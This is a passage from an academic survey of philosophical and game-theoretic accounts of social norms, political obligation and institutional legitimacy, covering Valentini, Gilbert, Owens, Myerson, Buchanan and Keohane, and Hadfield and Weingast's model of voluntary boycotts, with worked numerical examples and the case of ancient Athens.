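Even if the duty exists, it may be too weak to matter in the cases people care about most. Klosko's *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* (2024), from the same symposium, praises Valentini for finding a reason to obey the law that doesn't depend on what the law requires, but argues that this reason is strikingly weak. When people consider why they should pay taxes, they think of the services that taxes fund, not of how much their fellow citizens care about the norm of paying. Similarly, assaulting someone is wrong overwhelmingly because of the assault itself, and only slightly because it breaks a norm that other people care about.

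Valentini accepts much of this in her book, which describes the obligation to obey the law as "potentially rather weak" and no different in kind from the obligation to queue for a bus. When a law forbids something seriously wrong, breaking the norm often accounts for only a fraction of the wrong, and other moral reasons account for the rest. Valentini later answered all five contributors to the symposium in *Response to My Critics* (2024).

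The concession is consistent with the theory, which was never meant to establish a strong duty. But it means the deflationary view better explains why most important laws bind people. Klosko thinks a modified version of that view can explain more. People can disagree a lot about exactly what moral norms against assault or theft forbid. A law can settle such details, and people who already have a duty not to harm each other then have a reason to follow it.

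Klosko also suspects that Valentini's examples make norms look more pointless than they are, because the examples show norms as outsiders see them. Valentini found the British queue peculiar when first encountering it as an Italian visitor, but Klosko, who came to Britain from New York, found it useful and civilised. A visitor may see no purpose in the town's black clothes, while the widow is grateful not to have to look at bright colours that day. If so, ordinary kindness explains why you should wear the black suit.

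Respect still seems to explain something that kindness doesn't. Even if you know the widow won't notice what you wear, you might think it high-handed to ignore a custom the whole town cares about, though this suggests only a small duty.

The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. By Monti's test, a duty is merely weakly conventional when a prior duty explains it and the norm only makes compliance a way of fulfilling that prior duty. The agency-respect view has this structure, with respect for commitments as the prior duty. So Valentini and the deflationists disagree mainly about which prior duties exist.

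### Joint commitments

In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Margaret Gilbert argues that the obligation comes from a commitment people make together. On this account, a social rule exists when the members of a group have expressed their readiness to commit themselves jointly to a requirement and all know that they have. Each member then has a right to every other member's conformity. Gilbert doesn't regard the resulting obligations as moral. Even members of a Mafia-style organisation have such obligations, although moral demands outweigh these obligations.

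If the townspeople are jointly committed to both customs, they owe it to each other to wear the black clothes and the sashes, even though the black clothes are useless and everyone resents the sashes. People can owe each other things they dislike or see no point in. But you are a visitor who has joined no commitment, so you owe them nothing of this kind. This fits the thought that a local who turns up in blue lets the others down in a way a stranger doesn't.

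Valentini objects that joint commitments are plausible for contracts and small groups but not for whole societies. A queue-jumper told "You are violating our joint commitment" could reasonably ask what commitment that was. The joint-commitment account also implies that the queue-jumper wrongs everyone who upholds the norm, including people nowhere near the queue. Valentini holds that the norm's content determines whom a breach wrongs, if anyone. Jumping the queue wrongs the people waiting in it, even though the duty to follow the norm comes from respect for all its supporters.

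### The value of being bound

In *Bound by Convention* (2022), Owens starts from the idea that it can be good for people to be under an obligation. He remarks that his daughter usually needs his help to be a point of loyalty between them, something he is *obliged* to give. She wants the help, but she also wants a father who owes it to her. Owens calls this kind of interest a *deontic interest*. A social norm can bind people when it serves such interests, and a rule a family made up for itself would lack the richness and stability of one their society recognises.

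On this view, black clothes would mean more at the funeral because people have to wear them. If everyone dressed as they liked and most happened to choose black, it would be a lesser tribute to the dead. The sashes are different, because being obliged to wear one doesn't make anyone's life better. They keep people safe, but that is an ordinary reason for mourners to wear them, not the special kind that interests Owens.

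In a 2025 comparison of the two books, Testini raises the problem of honour cultures. Their norms also give shape and meaning to people's lives, but they require or permit a great deal of violence. To avoid endorsing them, Owens probably has to add that a norm binds people only if following it serves some further, undisputed value. But then a cherished but useless custom would not bind anyone, and the theory moves closer to the deflationary view that Owens rejects.

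Valentini's main objection is that Owens doesn't explain why what is good is also required. It may be good for neighbours to owe each other friendliness, but it doesn't follow that they do. Owens replies that the value of the obligation makes it intelligible for people to accept and act on it. Testini finds this inadequate, because some reasons justify an action without requiring it. The fact that a stranger would enjoy a gift justifies giving one, but no number of such reasons would oblige you to give it. Deontic interests likewise seem to show that a visitor may accept the rule about black clothes, but not that the visitor must.

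Testini develops the objection with an example of two tourists who wear their shoes into a Hindu temple. One has no intention of following local customs, while the other means to follow them but forgets. If a norm binds only those who have accepted it, the forgetful tourist has broken an obligation and the contemptuous one hasn't, which puts the blame on the wrong person. Owens explicitly denies that people have to choose a norm before it can bind them, so the example counts against him only if his theory can't support that denial. The gap between justifying and requiring is the deeper problem, and it would remain even if Owens could answer the example.

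Testini prefers Valentini's theory, with one minor change. Valentini uses the example of Luigi, a devout Catholic who is committed to Sunday Mass but bored by it, to show that people can support a norm without desiring to follow it. Testini answers that Luigi must at least desire a world in which people go to church, and would add this kind of desire to the conditions for a norm's existence. Testini's preference for the theory rests on the intuition that visitors really are obliged to take off their shoes, which is the kind of intuition Nieswandt doubts.

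### What remains of the coordination view

Scanlon's *principle of established practices*, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), ties duty most closely to coordination. It applies when an activity needs a rule and several rules that nobody could reasonably reject would serve. If a community generally accepts one of them, it is wrong to break it merely for convenience. The sash rule qualifies, because feeling silly is not a reasonable ground for rejecting a rule that saves lives. The custom of wearing black to funerals probably doesn't, because it is hard to see why funerals need a rule about colour.

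On Lovett's similar *fair share theory*, people ought to comply with norms when and because the norms help them meet their collective obligations. If the town must protect people who walk at night, wearing a sash is each mourner's share of the work. Mourners could also have a duty to wear black if the town has a collective obligation to honour its dead, but affection for the custom would not be enough to create that duty.

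If either of these principles is right, most of the coordination view still holds. The need for a common rule explains why there should be one, and general acceptance explains why people should follow this rule rather than another that would have worked equally well. But the duty also depends on a moral premise about what people can reasonably reject or what they owe collectively, and shared expectations don't supply that premise.

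On the deflationary view, coordination matters less but still matters a good deal, because conventions would still determine which side of the road drivers have a duty to keep to. A defender of the coordination view would have to give up the claim that the convention itself obligates anyone, and accept that the driver on the empty road may do nothing wrong by crossing to the other side.

The other theories separate duty from coordination more sharply. On Valentini's view, coordination is neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty. The norm of wearing black clothes binds people without coordinating them, and the friends who meet at Imelda's Inn every Friday coordinate although none of them is committed to a rule. Gilbert could say the same of the friends, and for Owens what matters is the value of being bound. But Valentini's theory also supports the coordination view against its original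 rival, which held that a norm must be correct on independent grounds before it can have authority. For Valentini, the norm need only be permissible. People may also commit themselves to a norm because it coordinates them, and then their reliance on it indirectly helps to give it force.

The duties in these cases may not all have the same source. Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions the value of searching for a single principle behind queues, the offside rule in football and the obligation to obey the law. The two funeral customs support that doubt. Mourners should wear the sashes because of the danger, while respect or kindness explains the black clothes better than any need to coordinate. The duty to wear a sash is also weightier, because going without one may get someone killed, whereas wearing blue may at worst hurt the family's feelings.

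## Can an institution be legitimate because people converge on it?

The town's funeral customs developed without anybody deciding on them. Suppose the town council now announces that mourners will wear yellow sashes from next month, while a retired teacher announces that they will wear green ones. Each mourner wants to wear the colour that drivers will be looking for, so each has to guess whose announcement other people will follow. Nearly everyone will guess the council's. But if people follow the council only because they expect each other to, its power over sashes rests on the same kind of expectation as the old customs. Some theorists think all political power rests on such expectations. It is harder to say whether the right to rule could rest on them too.

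### How expectations make a ruler

Some strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each secretly writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100, except that the player they named gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, thinks the players might well all name the one with the crown. Like the market inspector's announcement, the crown changes only what people expect of each other. It works only because the game has several equilibria. If players instead earned $100 each time anyone wrote their own name, they would all write their own names, even if someone wore the crown.

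Myerson's model of government uses a game with more conflict. Every day the inhabitants of an island meet in random pairs, and each pair finds a prize that either person can claim or leave. Suppose the prize is worth $20 and a fight costs each of them $5.

| | Second islander claims | Second islander leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First islander claims** | −5, −5 | 20, 0 |
| **First islander leaves** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

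As in Sugden's example of two people who want the same object, there are two equilibria in which one person claims the object and the other leaves it. In a third equilibrium, each person claims it 80% of the time. Someone who claims it then wins $20 one time in five and loses $5 the other four times, so the losses from fighting use up the whole value of the prizes.

The islanders can do better by treating one islander as leader and letting the leader announce each morning who should claim in each pair. Nobody has to enforce the announcement. If the leader tells you to leave, the other person expects to claim, so defiance costs you $5. Almost any way of choosing the leader would work, such as picking the tallest or loudest person, or holding a chess tournament or an election. The islanders could also limit the leader's power to half the island, or stop listening to a leader who loses an election,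 whose announcements would then have no effect.

Real governments have police, but police officers need reasons of their own to enforce the law. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, observes that drivers keep to the speed limit for fear of the police, and that the police enforce it for fear of their bosses. In the end, Basu argues, an interlocking system of beliefs explains why everyone behaves as they do. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, similarly call laws "cheap talk", because a ban does nothing to an offender unless other people react to it. (Those people need not be officials. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast have modelled a legal order that ordinary people enforce.)

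Hume similarly argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that fear and self-interest can support a government only if people already hold certain opinions, such as the belief that it has a right to power. He thought this was true even of the most despotic governments.

### Why power is not yet a right

The equilibrium account explains much of sociological legitimacy, the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule. If the islanders believe that the chess champion has this right, each can predict that the others will obey, which makes it sensible to obey too. The belief gives the champion power even if skill at chess doesn't qualify anyone to govern.

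Power can also outlast belief in its legitimacy. In a lecture, Basu (2022) quotes Václav Havel's essay about a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan, but displays it because everyone does and because leaving it out could get him into trouble. A regime with hardly any sociological legitimacy can last a long time if people keep expecting each other to comply.

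None of this shows that anyone ought to rule. Myerson's island also has equilibria in which a few bullies claim every prize and everyone else gives way, and others in which members of an upper class always claim from members of a lower class. A lower-class islander gets nothing from meeting an upper-class one, which is no better than the average result of constant fighting, but would lose $5 by standing firm alone. This outcome is what economists call Pareto optimal: every prize already goes to someone, so nobody can make the lower class better off without making the upper class worse off. Basu warns that a mercilessly oppressive society can be Pareto optimal.

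A ruler's own interests may limit their power to some extent. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) modelled leaders who compete for power and must promise their supporters rewards. Once in office, a leader is tempted to withhold them, so a leader whom nobody can judge will attract only limited support. A leader can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that could bring the leader down. This explains well why selfish rulers might accept constitutional limits, but it gives them a reason to satisfy only the people whose support they need, who may not include the lower class on the island.

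### Converging on a test

The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives convergence a different role. In *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), he argues that judgements of legitimacy solve a *metacoordination problem*, so called because people have to coordinate on how to treat the institutions that coordinate them. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, explain the view in detail. Its main steps are these:

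1. Institutions provide important benefits by coordinating what people do.
2. They can't do this at a reasonable cost unless enough people respect them, and don't decide afresh each time whether to cooperate.
3. People disagree about which institutions deserve this respect, because they disagree about justice and about what institutions are for.
4. If they all held out for the institution they thought best, few institutions would get enough support.
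5. So they need to converge on public standards that an institution must meet to earn their respect. The standards should require more than being better than nothing, but less than full justice or the best possible performance.

On Buchanan's view, people converge on standards that a leader can fail to meet, rather than on a leader, as they do on Myerson's island. The townspeople might agree, for example, that a council deserves their cooperation if it holds regular elections and publishes its accounts. Those who hate yellow sashes would then have a reason to follow the council's decision, but they would lose that reason if the council stopped publishing its accounts.

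Buchanan had already worked out such a test with the political scientist Robert Keohane, for global institutions such as the World Trade Organization. Their test has three main standards. The first, *minimal moral acceptability*, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice. At a minimum, it must respect the least controversial human rights, including the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence. The second, *comparative benefit*, requires it to provide benefits people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it wouldn't be too burdensome.

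The remaining standard is *institutional integrity*, which an institution lacks if its conduct departs grossly from its own procedures and goals. Under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods while it was under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most damaging charge was that UN bodies had not followed their own procedures for accountability.

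An institution can fall short on one standard and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane would accept some lack of integrity in a body that gave important protection to human rights, if the alternatives were worse. But they would not accept success at freeing trade as an excuse for a body that abused human rights.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these standards. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that it must give them the information they need to judge it and let them challenge the terms of its accountability. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, which does little to help the people its projects affect. If an institution persistently withholds the information, that alone is a reason to presume it illegitimate. This rule is sensible because outsiders can discover that an institution is hiding its records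 much more easily than they can learn what the records contain.

The test should appeal to moral reasons as well as to self-interest. An institution that people support only because it benefits them will lose their support when circumstances change and it no longer does. People who think it meets a fair standard are more likely to keep supporting it when it benefits them less.

### A right to be left alone

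In *Institutional Legitimacy*, N. P. Adams accepts Buchanan's problem but thinks a much weaker status is enough to solve it. An institution functions when enough people take up its roles and follow its rules. According to Adams, everyone else only has to refrain from forcibly stopping those people. He therefore defines legitimacy as only the right to function without coercive interference, although this may bring other rights with it in particular cases. Adams keeps the status weak because people who disagree deeply are more likely to converge on a less demanding standard.

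An institution's right to function comes from its members, who are generally free to associate and to live by rules they accept. Institutions, like individuals, have some freedom to act wrongly, but an institution forfeits its right to function if it violates other people's rights badly enough. Adams counts the mob and the Ku Klux Klan as illegitimate because they use violence, including murder. A golf club with a racist membership policy is legitimate on this view, though people may condemn it and protest against it.

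Adams also describes an institution that only gives advice. It recommends that women not work outside the home, and almost everyone chooses to follow the recommendation. The few women who want jobs then face stigma, poor schooling and employers who won't consider them. Adams thinks this puts the institution's legitimacy in question, even though it neither commands nor threatens anyone. The advice would be harmless if nobody followed it, so in this case people's convergence on the institution counts against its legitimacy.

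Adams argues in *Legitimacy and Institutional Purpose* that an institution's purpose affects how much it may do without losing its right to function. An ambulance driver with a badly injured patient may impose risks on bystanders that nobody may impose for fun. Similarly, institutions with morally required tasks may take greater risks than a social club. Many people think the state has such a task. But the state also concentrates great power, and most of its members never chose to join, so Adams can't defend its legitimacy on freedom of association alone.

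Adams gives convergence a smaller role than Buchanan does. Adams uses it to explain why people need a shared idea of legitimacy and why that idea should be modest, but holds that an institution's legitimacy depends mostly on how it treats people's rights.

### Who has to converge?

Maffettone and Ulas broadly support Buchanan's view but think it leaves two important questions open. The first is who has to converge on the standards for a global institution, which could be governments, individuals, campaign groups or some mixture of them. The second is what moral limits apply to how they converge, about which they think Buchanan says too little. The philosopher Rainer Forst's work on justice suggests a demanding process, in which everyone affected exchanges moral reasons as equals and aims at consensus. Bernard Williams required only that those in power offer a justification to each person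 subject to them. The justification may appeal to tradition, and not everyone has to accept it. Maffettone and Ulas take this less demanding approach to mean that an institution may be legitimate simply because enough people go along with it.

Maffettone and Ulas propose that the right process depends on the circumstances, and that an emergency can justify a less demanding one. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization publicly shamed states that ignored its guidance, and issued travel warnings without a mandate to do so. Governments accepted this because they agreed about the danger and wanted the same result. Maffettone and Ulas think this unspoken agreement was enough to make the new powers legitimate, even before governments wrote them into the rules in 2005. If the organisation had done the same over poor food hygiene, they argue, it would have needed governments'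 explicit agreement, because governments might have complied for many different reasons, some while hiding their hostility.

It also matters whether an institution already exists. Maffettone and Ulas think the euro should have begun with wide deliberation and referendums in every member country, since without agreement there would simply have been no euro. Now that countries depend on it, the same demand could make it collapse, with capital flight and defaults on public debt. General acquiescence may therefore be enough to make the euro legitimate today, even if the currency union treats some countries unjustly.

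Their last example is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and is unknown to most people. They argue that its standards will in practice be decided by the governments, experts and activists who take an interest. This may be unavoidable, but it is a poor example of convergence. People who don't know that a bank exists haven't accepted any standard for it, and a powerful institution could benefit from staying obscure. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement to inform outsiders is a useful safeguard.

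### Could a stable tyranny qualify?

The equilibrium account alone can't establish that an institution is normatively legitimate. Suppose a dictator has ruled for forty years, and everyone obeys because everyone else does. If convergence were enough for legitimacy, the dictator would have the right to rule, and the secret police would strengthen that claim by making obedience more reliable. This objection doesn't affect Myerson's and Basu's explanations of power, because they don't infer legitimacy from convergence.

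Converging on a standard doesn't solve the problem by itself. The dictator's subjects might all agree that the founder's eldest child should rule, and the dictator might be that child. But if they learned this standard in the dictator's own schools, the regime would be meeting a standard it had set for itself.

Buchanan avoids this result by requiring a morally defensible practice for judging institutions, so not every agreement counts. Maffettone and Ulas make this requirement more definite with two limits that apply in all circumstances. First, an institution can't be legitimate if it systematically violates basic human rights, which rules out a dictator who relies on torture. Second, people's acceptance of an institution doesn't count if the institution used its own power to produce it, which rules out a dictator who relies on indoctrination. The second limit is a version of what Williams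 called the *critical theory principle*.

Buchanan and Keohane rule out the torturer by requiring a legitimate institution to be minimally morally acceptable. They reject requiring every state's consent as well, because that would give tyrannies a veto. Adams holds that a regime that commits serious enough violations forfeits its right to function, however many people support it.

All of these theories avoid the objection by adding a moral premise that doesn't come from convergence. Torture would disqualify a regime even if everyone had agreed on a standard that allowed it. Scanlon's principle of established practices likewise depends on a premise about what people can reasonably reject. Convergence can still settle which of several acceptable institutions people should support, which matters a good deal when they would each have chosen a different one.

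It is harder to judge a mild autocrat who holds no elections but doesn't torture or indoctrinate anyone, and whose subjects put up with him. Maffettone and Ulas would presumably not think compliance alone is enough to make a new regime legitimate in quiet times. But if the regime has lasted for decades and its fall would probably start a civil war, it looks a lot like their euro case. They admit that their view gives powerful people an incentive to avoid proper scrutiny at the start and make their removal too disruptive. They compare this to the way insurance encourages carelessness and think the benefits outweigh this risk, which is easier to accept for a currency than for a government.

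Buchanan and Keohane's standards, if we apply them to states, are harder for the autocrat to meet. They require that people be able to challenge the terms on which their rulers answer to them, and a ruler who really allowed that might soon lose autocratic power. But the standards allow exceptions when the alternatives are bad enough. Adams might count the autocrat as legitimate, depending on whether rule without elections is itself a serious violation of rights. Legitimacy would bring less on his view, though, because it would protect the regime from forcible interference without in itself giving anyone a duty to obey.

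Someone who thinks every adult is entitled to a vote will want to add democracy to the minimum. The metacoordination view doesn't show that this is a mistake. But each added requirement gives people something else to disagree about, and a standard that too few people accept can't do the job Buchanan wanted it for.

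## How do shared classifications and voluntary punishment keep norms in force?

Mourners who wear the wrong colour of sash put themselves in danger on the dark road, so nobody has to punish them. Most norms aren't like that. A trader gains by cheating a customer, so a norm against cheating lasts only if somebody punishes cheats. Police and courts can do this, but communities have often managed without police. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) lists medieval Iceland, the merchant guilds of medieval Europe, and California during the gold rush, before it had a state government. In these places ordinary people did much of the punishing, often by refusing to deal with the offender.

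Punishment by someone the breach did not harm is called third-party punishment, and it is common. The Ju/'hoansi Bushmen of Namibia, for example, enforce norms with put-downs, mockery, complaints and occasionally violence. But it is puzzling, because the punisher gives something up while everyone benefits. People also have to agree on what deserves punishment, or they will punish different things. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a model that deals with both problems together.

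### Two buyers, one seller and no police

Suppose two bakers, Anna and Ben, buy flour from the same miller every month. They pay in advance, so the miller can take their money and then deliver less than they paid for. No one can force the miller to do anything, and the bakers can't meet to make a plan. Each baker can respond to a bad delivery only by refusing to buy the following month.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) describes this situation, though it doesn't specify flour as the product. The seller could be any potential wrongdoer and the buyers any potential victims who can impose some penalty. Hadfield and Weingast suggest a landlord and serfs as another example.

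The bakers also disagree about what counts as a bad delivery. Anna sells at a Saturday market and considers late flour a breach of contract. Ben doesn't mind waiting but won't accept damp sacks. Hadfield and Weingast call each buyer's private way of judging an *idiosyncratic logic*, and assume that nobody else can work it out with reasonable effort. If Anna stopped buying whenever she felt cheated, Ben wouldn't know when to join her and the miller wouldn't know which deliveries to avoid. In most earlier models of reputation, this problem doesn't arise because everyone is assumed to agree on what cheating is.

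The bakers need a public way of sorting deliveries into wrongful and not wrongful, which Hadfield and Weingast call a *common logic*. Their examples include the English common law, rabbinical teachings and the customs of a village as its elders explain them. Whoever supplies the common logic is a *classification institution*. It can tell Anna and Ben when to boycott, but it has no power to punish anyone.

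### Why one boycotter is too few

Three quantities determine whether a boycott works. *P* is the price each baker pays, and *c* is what a proper delivery costs the miller. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value today of one unit of money next month. For simplicity, any wrongful delivery saves the miller all of *c* and is worth nothing to the baker.

Cheating one baker therefore gains the miller *c* now. Each baker who boycotts next month costs the miller a profit of *P* − *c*, which is worth δ(*P* − *c*) today. One boycotter fails to deter the miller if *c* is greater than δ(*P* − *c*), and two succeed if *c* is less than 2δ(*P* − *c*). Solving each condition for *c* gives the range in which the bakers can stop the cheating together but not alone:

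δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ)

Let the price be 10 and δ be 0.9, so that the miller values 10 next month as much as 9 today. The lower limit is 9/1.9, or about 4.74, and the upper limit is 18/2.8, or about 6.43.

| Cost of a proper delivery (saved by cheating) | Loss from one boycotter | Loss from two boycotters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.00 | 5.40 | 10.80 | One boycotter is enough |
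| 5.50 | 4.05 | 8.10 | Only two together deter |
| 7.00 | 2.70 | 5.40 | Even two fail |

Hadfield and Weingast assume that *c* lies in the middle range, where each baker needs the other's help to deter the miller from cheating. The range depends on δ, which measures how much the miller cares about the future. If δ were only 0.5, the range would run from 3.33 to 5, and a miller with costs of 5.50 would cheat whatever the bakers did.

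### Why punish a wrong done to somebody else?

Suppose the miller cheats Anna, and the village elders class the delivery as wrongful. Ben's own flour was fine. Joining Anna's boycott will cost him a month's profit and won't get her money back, and in the model he doesn't care about her at all.

A made-up example shows why Ben might still join. Suppose good flour is worth 15 to each baker, and without deterrence the miller cheats each of them one month in five. A baker's average monthly profit is then 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2, so even an unprotected baker would rather buy than boycott. But if the threat of joint boycotts stopped all the cheating, the profit would be 5. Ben would give up 2 this month to gain 3 more in every later month, and at a discount factor of 0.9 those gains are worth 27 today.

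Ben can secure these gains only by affecting what Anna and the miller believe. The bakers' businesses change over time, so Anna can't be certain that the common logic still suits Ben. If he boycotts, she concludes that it does, but if he keeps buying from the miller, she concludes that he has given up on the arrangement and stops boycotting, since a lone boycott is useless. The miller can then cheat both of them safely. Ben therefore punishes a wrong done to Anna to signal that he still finds the arrangement worth supporting.

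Someone also has to start the boycott. In the 2011 version of the model, Anna boycotts for two months and announces which common logic she is following, and Ben joins in the second month. Anna loses more than Ben and risks getting nothing for it, so the common logic has to suit her better than it has to suit him. With the numbers above, Hadfield and Weingast's formulas imply that Ben will join even if the common logic classes only about 7% of the deliveries he considers wrongful as wrongful. If Anna thinks there is an even chance that he will join, she needs the figure for her own deliveries to be about 31%.

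This explanation doesn't rely on anger or a taste for fairness, which behavioural economists often use to explain costly punishment. It also avoids a standard assumption in game theory, that people punish anyone who fails to punish a wrongdoer, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast reject that assumption partly because it is hard to find a reason for such behaviour outside the equilibrium itself.

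Their own explanation, though, requires a demanding inference, since one missed boycott has to convince everyone that the arrangement is finished. If Anna thought that Ben had merely forgotten, or had needed flour for a wedding, Ben could skip a boycott with little consequence. The bakers could also be stuck in an equilibrium in which nobody ever boycotts, and the model doesn't explain how communities come to choose a common logic. The bakers also get little practice at punishing. When the threat works, the miller doesn't cheat, so they rarely see each other punish anyone, a gap that later work on arbitrary rules tries to fill.

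A larger group also has a free-rider problem. If a hundred bakers buy from the miller and a boycott needs only sixty of them, each baker may leave it to the others. Hadfield and Weingast admit that this could destroy the arrangement. They conjecture that it can survive if only a few people can punish any one breach, because each person's choice then still affects what the others believe. That is plausible for a village or a guild, where people notice who keeps trading with a cheat, but less plausible for a city of strangers.

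### From boycotts to the rule of law

A community can rely on a common logic only if both bakers find it worth supporting. Hadfield and Weingast argue that it will therefore tend to have features that people associate with the rule of law.

One is *generality*. If Anna proposed a common logic that condemned late flour and nothing else, Ben would have no reason to join her boycotts. The logic has to cover enough of the wrongs that matter to him. It will probably also use abstract terms, because neither Anna nor the elders know the details of his business. A rule that flour must be fit for baking is more likely to satisfy him than a list of past quarrels about other people's flour. This argument doesn't assume that the bakers value equal treatment for its own sake.

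*Stability* matters to the bakers for longer than it matters to the miller. The miller needs a rule to stay the same only from choosing how to deliver until the elders judge the delivery. But Ben is giving up profit today for protection over many years, which isn't worthwhile if the rule may change next spring.

Even a stable rule leaves some cases unsettled. Next year Ben may invent a loaf that needs a flour nobody has ordered before, and the miller may get the order wrong in a new way. Ben can trust the common logic to cover such cases only if he will get a chance to present his evidence and arguments. The hearing should also be public, so that Anna can learn how the elders reason and predict what they will do in her own cases. Hadfield and Weingast call these features *open process* and *public reasoning*.

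*Impersonal reasoning* means that the result doesn't depend on who applies the rules. If one of the elders is the miller's cousin, Ben has to predict that elder's loyalties as well as the rules, and hope that Anna predicts them the same way. For a similar reason, Anna can't offer her own judgement as the common logic.

Communities also need a single, clear set of classifications. If the bakers might interpret a ruling differently, Anna won't know whether Ben missed a boycott because he has stopped supporting the arrangement or because he thought the delivery was acceptable. Communities therefore need someone who can make final decisions in doubtful cases, such as a supreme court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. Hadfield and Weingast call this *authoritative stewardship*.

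The result is close to a famous list by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". For Fuller, a legal system is one whose rules are more or less:

1. general;
2. public;
3. prospective, meaning that they apply only to later conduct;
4. clear;
5. free of contradictions;
6. possible to obey;
7. stable;
8. applied by officials as announced.

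Hadfield and Weingast include everything on Fuller's list except the requirement that rules be possible to obey. They could easily have added it, since a boycott can't deter a miller from something the miller can't avoid. They also include neutral reasoning, an open process and a single final authority, which aren't on Fuller's list.

Hadfield and Weingast's reasons are different from Fuller's. He thought that people can't follow rules that are secret, contradictory or constantly changing, and that governing people by proper rules respects them as responsible agents. His list is about what a ruler owes the person who has to obey. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, most of the features are there to satisfy the people who do the punishing. The miller has to understand the common logic for it to deter cheating, but doesn't have to benefit from it. With the price fixed, the miller is worse off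 when cheating is unprofitable. A person facing an accusation might well prefer Fuller's reasons, especially since the model sets aside the danger that a baker will make a false complaint to get more out of the miller.

Hadfield and Weingast's formal proof assumes that the common logic is public, clear and stable, and shows that a boycotting equilibrium can then exist. It doesn't show that every such equilibrium needs all these features, and they say they haven't established how ambiguous the logic could be before the equilibrium failed. Their arguments for openness and impersonal reasoning are informal. Still, it is reasonable to conjecture that a community that depends on volunteers will keep them longer if its rulings have these features.

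### Ancient Athens

Athens is a good historical case because it had courts but no specialised agency to enforce their decisions. The legal scholar Paul Gowder (2016) describes a city of perhaps 30,000 full citizens and considerably more non-citizens. The citizens made all important decisions in a public assembly, and large popular courts heard their disputes. In his chapter *Isonomia* (a Greek word for legal equality), Gowder concludes that this system achieved a surprisingly robust version of the rule of law.

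The juries did two of the jobs that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires. Gowder (2016) argues in *The logic of commitment* that they settled legal disagreements and let a large body of citizens show each other that they were committed to the law. A powerful man who ignored a verdict would know that many citizens had supported it, and so would each of those citizens.

At the end of the fifth century BC, a short-lived oligarchy overthrew the city's democracy. Once the democrats were back in power, there was an amnesty for the conflict, and it held remarkably well, though many of them must have wanted revenge. In *The logic of coordination*, Gowder argues that they kept to the amnesty because they had learned that they needed the rule of law to defend their democracy together. If jurors had convicted old enemies despite the amnesty, other citizens would have had less reason to expect them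 to uphold the law the next time it was in danger. Ben boycotts for a similar reason, but the democrats had to show their commitment by not punishing people.

Athenians had not always been so careful. During the war with Sparta, vandals mutilated sacred statues called Herms, and a scandal broke out over the profanation of secret religious rites. Frightened citizens thought conspirators were a greater danger than the loss of their legal system. Gowder thinks they were mistaken, but the episode broadly fits the theory that people stop enforcing the law when protecting it no longer seems worth the immediate sacrifice.

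In *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens*, Fleck and Hanssen offer another explanation for the Athenians' success. They argue that how much a society gains or loses by committing to the rule of law depends on how it creates its wealth, and they apply this idea to Athens in the fourth century BC. Both explanations could be true, since changes in the economy might explain why the commitment became worthwhile, and the juries might explain how citizens kept it. But we can't tell from one city's history how much either of them mattered.

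### People whose help nobody needs

According to Gowder, Athenian law satisfied the rule of law fairly well, except that it was not general towards women, foreigners and slaves. These groups made up most of the population.

Gowder's explanation is that male citizens had the wealth, weapons and organisation to force magistrates and rich men to obey the law. The poorest male citizens were part of this force and had equal legal rights. Women, slaves and *metics* (resident foreigners) were not part of it and had no power to insist on rights of their own.

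Hadfield and Weingast's model allows this result. Suppose a third baker, Carla, also buys from the miller. If Anna and Ben can stop the cheating without her, they don't need a common logic that protects her. Hadfield and Weingast note that if A and B belong to the elite and C is a peasant, the common logic may count a delivery as wrongful only when the victim is one of the elite. Carla's position would improve if the miller might be able to sell to only two of the three bakers next month, with each pair equally likely. Any two of them might then have to punish him, so the common logic would have to satisfy all three.

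The 2014 article is less clear about this. It first says that the universality requirement rules out systems of privilege, because people who suffer under them are unlikely to support the law. But Hadfield and Weingast add in a footnote that the common logic has to protect only the people who are essential to enforcement. This is a large concession, since most systems of privilege in history have excluded people the privileged did not need as enforcers.

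It isn't enough for the excluded people to be useful in some other way. Slaves did a great deal of work in Athens, but their owners could force them to do it. The serfs in Hadfield and Weingast's example are better placed only if they can withhold something that the landlord can't take.

Hadfield and Weingast try to explain what keeps such a legal order going. They describe their work as social science rather than moral theory, and they don't address whether anyone ought to obey the order. Their model gives good reason to expect that an institution that relies on volunteers will have to offer them something to keep its power, but it doesn't show that the institution is legitimate.

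Even the volunteers may get very little protection. In the bakers' example, Ben will support a common logic that ignores more than nine in ten of the wrongs he suffers, because the only alternative in the model is no protection at all. He would be in a stronger position if another set of elders offered him better terms. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that rival institutions competed in this way in medieval Europe. Where people have no such choice, their willingness to uphold a norm may show only that they prefer it to chaos. This is a problem for theories on which acquiescence can make an institution legitimate.

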